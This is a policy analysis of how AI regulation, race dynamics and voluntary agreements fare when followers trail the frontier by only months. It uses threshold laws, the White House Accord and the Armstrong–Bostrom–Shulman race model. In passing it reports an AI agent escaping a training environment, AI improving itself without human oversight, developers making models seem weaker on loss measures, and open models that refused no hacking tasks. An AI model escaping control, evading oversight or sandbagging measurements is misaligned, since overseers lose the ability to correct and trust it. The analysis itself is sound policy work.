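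That is sound advice for false alarms, because the closer look can clear a model like Grok 4 if it turns out to be unremarkable. It doesn't help with models that the filter misses. K2.5 would reach the second stage only if the law had another trigger, such as a high score on an independent test. A law could require a closer look at any model that either passes 10²⁵ FLOP or comes within ten points of the best model on an agreed index.

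SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. But the department must keep the term "frontier model" limited to models at the frontier, so an update seems more likely to raise the threshold than to extend the law to developers behind the frontier.

Both laws also rely on developers to report honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers complain that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Bommasani and colleagues give a similar warning, citing an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and many did not comply.

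### Four other ways to decide who is covered

| Approach | Whom it covers | How a government could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Anyone whose model reaches a set level of ability | Test models before release and block or delay dangerous ones |
| Rules on companies | Developers above a certain size or level of AI spending | Audits, inspections, reports and fines |
| Duties on hosts and deployers | Companies that run models or build them into products | Licences, customer checks and fines |
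| Liability | Whoever a court finds responsible for harm | Lawsuits after the event |

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring the danger itself. The computing for ten attempts at AISI's simulated company network with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, although designing good tests and paying experts costs far more. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release, but only for models that define the frontier. That would leave out a developer whose model reaches the same dangerous level six months later.

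For open-weight models, the timing of the test matters most, because a test can only keep people from getting the model if it happens before the weights are published. AISI reported on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability 34 days after Moonshot had published the weights. Defenders can still learn from such a test what to expect. However, a Chinese developer has no duty to submit its model to a British or American agency.

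American testing has so far focused on the models that are easiest to control. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework covers some closed models but apparently no open ones.

Rules that apply to companies don't require classifying every model. They work best for risks that grow with a developer's own resources, such as weak security around unreleased models, or AI systems that do much of the company's research. Smaller developers have less powerful internal models, so leaving them out does less harm for these risks.

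The usual measures of company size work poorly for AI rules. Bommasani and colleagues point out that DeepSeek built an influential model as a small company, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic had few employees relative to their importance. A rule based on size could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. SB 53's revenue test, which became law three months after their report, has some of these faults. Z.ai had $105 million in revenue in 2025, so in 2026 it would be exempt from the law's heavier duties even with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Alibaba would have to meet all of those duties for an equally capable model.

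Lawmakers could count a company's yearly spending on AI computing instead. That would include spending on experiments, and companies would find it harder to avoid the rules by keeping each training run just under a limit. But it would still miss fast followers, since they spend much less.

**Duties on hosts and deployers** can cover a foreign model through the domestic companies that run it. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Microsoft wants more companies to verify their customers' identities, with stricter checks where the risk is higher. An American host could refuse to run a Chinese model that lacks safeguards, even if the model's developer ignored American law.

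These checks work best while good models are too large to run without rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on a consumer graphics card catch up with the leading models within a year. If that also holds for hacking, customer checks would delay criminals by at most five to eight months after the release of a dangerous open-weight model, because by then they could run a similarly dangerous model at home. A determined criminal could also use a host in a country without such checks.

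Customer checks also intrude on customers who have done nothing wrong. Many hosts promise not to keep their customers' data, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to watch for misuse. Checking only identities is less intrusive, but it does not show what a customer is doing.

**Liability** could cover developers of any size without a threshold, but it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. A year of Z.ai's revenue would cover about a tenth of the damage from a $1 billion catastrophe. Google could pay for all of it, so the prospect of a lawsuit should make Google more careful.

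An American court would also struggle to collect from a Chinese developer with no property in the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing for their models, so the court would have no payments to seize. It could hold the American companies responsible for harm their own products cause. That gives them a reason to test the models they adopt, but it does not help against a criminal who downloads the same weights. When several companies have modified and renamed a model, it can also be hard to prove whose mistake caused the harm.

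A leader's secret model and a follower's public one need different approaches. Company rules make sense for the secret model, while the public one calls for capability tests before publication, backed by duties on hosts. Fogelson and colleagues warn that if cheap models catch up, regulators will need either the cooperation of many developers or controls built into chips, which would require new technology and strong political will.

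### Rules for every developer

California may soon try to require that cooperation by law. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

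These are still proposals. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom planned an order to help agencies prepare for the new rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on them from January. It also reports on a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would set a federal minimum for AI rules.

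Applying the rules to every developer would close the gap that left K2.5 uncovered, but compliance would take a larger share of small companies' revenue. If the required testing cost $2 million a year, it would take about 2 percent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue and 0.003 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Strict rules for all developers could therefore strengthen the leaders' position unless more dangerous models carried stricter duties. A shutdown order would also do little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

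### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Governments have also asked developers to make promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

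*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". They have since become somewhat more concrete. In December, Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies have until 31 December to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House has also considered making the agreement binding.

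The signatories include most of the leading developers. In October, four of the five best models on the Artificial Analysis index were theirs, and the fifth was Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. The gap is larger when measured by use, because no Chinese developer signed and Chinese models handle about half of OpenRouter's tokens. Microsoft and Amazon, two rich American companies, also did not sign. Amazon's Ergo is the best American open-weight model.

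The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

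So OpenAI and Anthropic have made both sets of promises, while Google and Meta have made only the Accord's. The Accord has nearly the right members to address risks inside the leading companies, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and its value there will depend on how independent the auditors are. It lacks the developers who matter most for risks from open weights. Amazon could join easily, but Moonshot would be much harder to bring in, because the government that would have to invite it has accused it of stealing American technology.

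## Does a lead of a few months buy safety or power?

A lead of a few months gives a developer time for one short pause to make a system safer, but it is too short for most economic or military advantages to become permanent. The main exception would be AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because the leading developer could then make years of ordinary progress in a few months.

### Two reasons to stay ahead

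A lead could improve safety because a developer that is far enough ahead can hold back a model that behaves strangely, work out what went wrong and still release first. Gundlach and colleagues see this benefit in a long lead, but they also warn that small groups could use the time to accumulate power.

People who make the power argument want a lead to build up over time, because a company or country with the best AI could use it to gain economic or military strength that its rivals cannot undo later.

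| Argument | Premise | What a lag of a few months does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The lead is longer than the safety work takes | Removes it for research that takes years, but not for quick repairs |
| Safety | The leader uses the time to make its systems safer | Weakens it, because a rival is close behind |
| Safety | Followers adopt the same safeguards, or can do little harm without them | Makes it matter more, because followers soon have the same capabilities |
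| Power | The leader can use its advantage before rivals have it too | Removes it for most uses, since factories and armies change slowly |
| Power | The gains last after rivals catch up | Leaves it as uncertain as before |
| Power | Rivals do not interfere in the meantime | Leaves it as uncertain as before |

How long a leader can slow down depends on its nearest rival, which is often another leading developer. If normal progress counts as a speed of 1, then

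months until the rival draws level = lead in months / (rival's speed − leader's speed)

| Leader's speed | With a 3-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 3 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 24 months |
| 0.9 | 30 months | 120 months |

The table is based on the assumption that the rival keeps going at full speed. A follower that relies on copying might slow down too if the leader paused, which would make the lead last a little longer. But a leader can use its lead only once, so a developer that was three months ahead has none left for the next problem after a three-month pause.

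OpenAI has already used some of its lead this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause model training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI said this second pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a developer with close rivals will sometimes pause training, at least after a serious incident.

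### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much risk developers would take if the first to build a very powerful AI won everything. In its model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first.

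The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its safety level at least Δ below the leader's, so it could expect no more than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The second team will not try to overtake as long as

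s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake:

leader's safety level = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

The paper's formulas also give the average risk over all possible capabilities, for teams that know different amounts about each other:

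| Teams | Weight of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra rivals usually increase the risk. When every team's capability is known, this is because they shrink the leader's expected advantage. That advantage is µ / (n + 1), which in the first two rows is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The risk falls when capability matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting precautions. It also falls when the teams mind less about losing to each other.

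More surprisingly, knowing how close rivals are can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows the race is close also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the result, so it has more reason to make the cut than a team that knows nothing about its rivals. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust that an agreement needs.

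These patterns have exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. When µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to convert months of lead into the model's units. The model also assumes a single finish line. If followers can match the winner within months, they lose less by coming second, and enmity should fall along with the lead. If the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, for example, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. A short lag is therefore most dangerous when developers still believe that the first to finish will win everything.

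### Is the lead too short to justify looser rules?

Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief rests on three premises, and Abiri rejects all of them:

- Moving faster creates a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.
- Safety rules slow developers down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD.
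- Winning the race makes a country safer. Abiri expects a race without rules to help attackers first with hacking and disinformation and later with biological weapons, and to end in AI systems that nobody controls.

The reply about lasting leads is the strongest, because the lags measured in months are also short. The reply about the cost of rules is less well supported, because much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental regulation. Car makers had years to adapt to new standards, but an AI developer can lose first place within three months.

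A short lead can also be an argument against slowing down. A country whose rival is a year behind can adopt careful rules and stay ahead, but the same rules might lose it the lead if the rival is only three months behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless.

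Which side is right depends partly on the kind of rule. A rule that makes all of a developer's research 10 percent slower would use up a three-month lead in 30 months. A one-month safety test before each release makes every release a month late, but the delay does not build up, because the developer can train its next model during the test. Rules on securing model weights or reporting incidents may hardly slow research. Abiri's conclusion therefore holds well for testing, security and reporting, and less well for rules that would slow every stage of development.

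### When a few months could be decisive

The power argument is most plausible if AI starts to do much of the work of AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls this the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further and compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", as Axios reported in July.

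Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its models become good enough to make its research ten times as fast. Over the next three months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at its old pace. The follower then reaches the same point and speeds up as well. It remains three months behind, but the gap in progress is now ten times as large.

The gap grows much faster if each improvement speeds up the next. For example, the leader might make two months' worth of ordinary progress in the first month, four in the second and eight in the third, with the follower going through the same stages three months later.

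| Months since the leader's speed-up began | Leader's progress since then | Follower's progress beyond the same point | Gap, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 6 | 126 | 14 | 112 |

After six months, the follower is still only three months behind, but that gap now equals more than nine years of ordinary progress. Progress has already sped up, though less sharply. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, so a four-month lag now covers about as much progress as a lag of seven or eight months once did.

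Nobody has yet seen growth like that in the table, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could stop it early. As of October, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up from AI in its own progress. Even a developer with a huge research lead would have to turn it into power in the physical world, where building factories and weapons takes time. Hacking is a likelier route to quick dominance, since a better model can attack an enemy's computers as soon as it is ready.

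The same scenario weakens the safety argument. A leader that could gain nine years on its rivals in six months would have a very strong reason not to stop, and its staff would have little time to check what the AI was changing. For this reason, and because researchers are still so uncertain about how to align such AI, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to rule out AI improving itself without human oversight.

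### Deterrence between a few rivals

Rivals may act before they know whether a lead will be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one country dominance. A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. They argued that this threat would deter states from seeking dominance, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

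If the threat works, no lead, however long, turns into dominance. But it works only if rivals notice the project in time, know which state is behind it and can damage it. These conditions are most realistic when there are two or three great powers whose largest projects occupy huge data centres.

Deterring dangerous AI projects with the threat of sabotage becomes harder as the number of capable developers grows. If a state has a 90 percent chance of noticing each dangerous project in time, it has an 81 percent chance of noticing both of two projects but only a 35 percent chance of noticing all of ten. Sabotage also doesn't work against a model whose weights are already public. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pair deterrence with efforts to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, who might not be deterred.

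A short lag also makes sabotage less necessary, because a state that expects to catch up in three months has little reason to risk a war. That restraint would disappear if the state believed those three months would be decisive. It would then have to judge quickly, from incomplete intelligence, whether a rival's research had begun to accelerate, and a mistake could start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

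### The proposal for agreed limits

Leading developers have begun looking for a way to slow down together. In late July, more than 1,200 of their employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and Pachocki both signed. In September, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly.

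On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they accept that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and they still want to build smarter AI. According to Constantin's summary, developers could loosen a limit as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

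OpenAI prefers to measure models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pre-training loss, so the two always rank models in the same order. Pachocki had suggested a week earlier that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, because a developer could make a model seem weaker than it was by training it on less of the kind of text used in the test. And a limit on loss would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which does not count towards the limit.

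On the first problem, Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models with equal loss suggests that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over directly to closed models, and developers under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. Loss would therefore work better as one measure among several than as the limit itself.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Anthropic has partly addressed the question of checking. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents,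 and how the company divides its computing power. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to share such figures on their own, because their competitors might not do the same.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A cap would let rivals catch up with Anthropic, so the proposal is not simply self-serving. But each company has an interest in basing the cap on a measure that leaves out its own strengths, which is a good reason to have someone else choose the measure.

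### Would the limits hold with outsiders months behind?

Axios compares slowing down to a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. An agreement with reliable checks can solve this problem among its members, but it does not restrain developers outside it.

The figures for open-weight models allow a rough estimate of how long the members would have. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model was about 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, and Ivanov found that the best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year. If the members stopped completely, outsiders would draw level in about seven months. If the members accepted a cap on loss and kept improving at 6.9 points a year, it would take about 15 months:

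8 / (13.3 − 6.9) = 1.25 years

Outsiders might take longer than this, because they would have fewer new methods to copy and no stronger models to distill. But K3.1 Pro has probably narrowed the gap since then.

An agreement could still hold for those 7 to 15 months if members trusted each other, but it would become harder to maintain as an outsider approached the limit. Members could promise to stay below the limit only while all other developers did, which would protect their business and make the agreement easier to join. But the least careful developer able to exceed the limit would then decide when it ended.

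An agreement can last longer only if it includes the followers or holds them back. Export controls may already account for some months of the lag, and tighter ones could add more, but a government trying to slow China's developers will find it harder to get them to sign. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and says the risks "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories".

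A limit that gains seven months is still worth having if the members know what to do with the time, such as repairing a known fault in their monitoring or warning governments about a new capability. They could not count on a general solution to alignment arriving within seven months, because nobody knows how long that would take.

### Alignment with many developers

A system is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend. When only one or two developers have the most capable systems, the main concern is whether those systems are aligned. When many developers have nearly equal systems, Fogelson and colleagues point out that the outcome could depend on how well aligned the average system is, or the best aligned one, or the worst.

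Safety depends on the worst-aligned system if a single failure can cause irreversible harm, for instance by helping to release an engineered disease. It depends more on the average system if harms are limited and well-behaved systems can offset them, as when many defensive systems block a few that commit fraud. It could depend on the best-aligned system if that system were able to protect everyone from the rest.

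Suppose each developer's system has a 2 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, independently of the others.

| Developers | Chance that at least one system is misaligned | Chance that most systems are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 45% | practically zero |

Adding developers makes the world much more dangerous if one bad system is enough for a catastrophe, and slightly safer if a majority of systems must be bad. But the systems are not independent, because developers copy each other's methods, distill the same models and build on the same open weights, so one hidden flaw could affect many of them. For a given average failure rate, shared flaws make it less likely that at least one system fails but more likely that most of them fail together.

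There are also more systems than developers, because anyone can strip the safety training from an open-weight model. If the outcome depends on the worst system, it could depend on any of these modified versions.

A low rate of misbehaviour may not be enough either, because more capable models can do more damage. Fogelson and colleagues suggest measuring expected harm, which is the share of tasks on which a model misbehaves multiplied by the damage it does each time. If the rate of misbehaviour halves every year while the damage per incident triples, expected harm grows by half each year.

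The same calculation shows how little protection a short lag gives. Suppose the leader's model misbehaves on one task in 10,000, and a careless follower's model on one in 100. If the possible damage triples each year, a model four months behind can do about 69 percent as much damage per incident as the leader's. The follower's expected harm per task is then about 69 times the leader's.

OpenAI favours spreading AI widely, arguing in one essay that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed. In another, it acknowledges that a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions has not found the right balance. Distributing power while preventing such harm is easier if defences improve as quickly as capabilities spread.

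A careful leader can help by repairing software flaws early and publishing its safety methods. Followers have copied new techniques within months, so they could copy a safety technique just as fast. They may not want to, though, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks that testers gave them.
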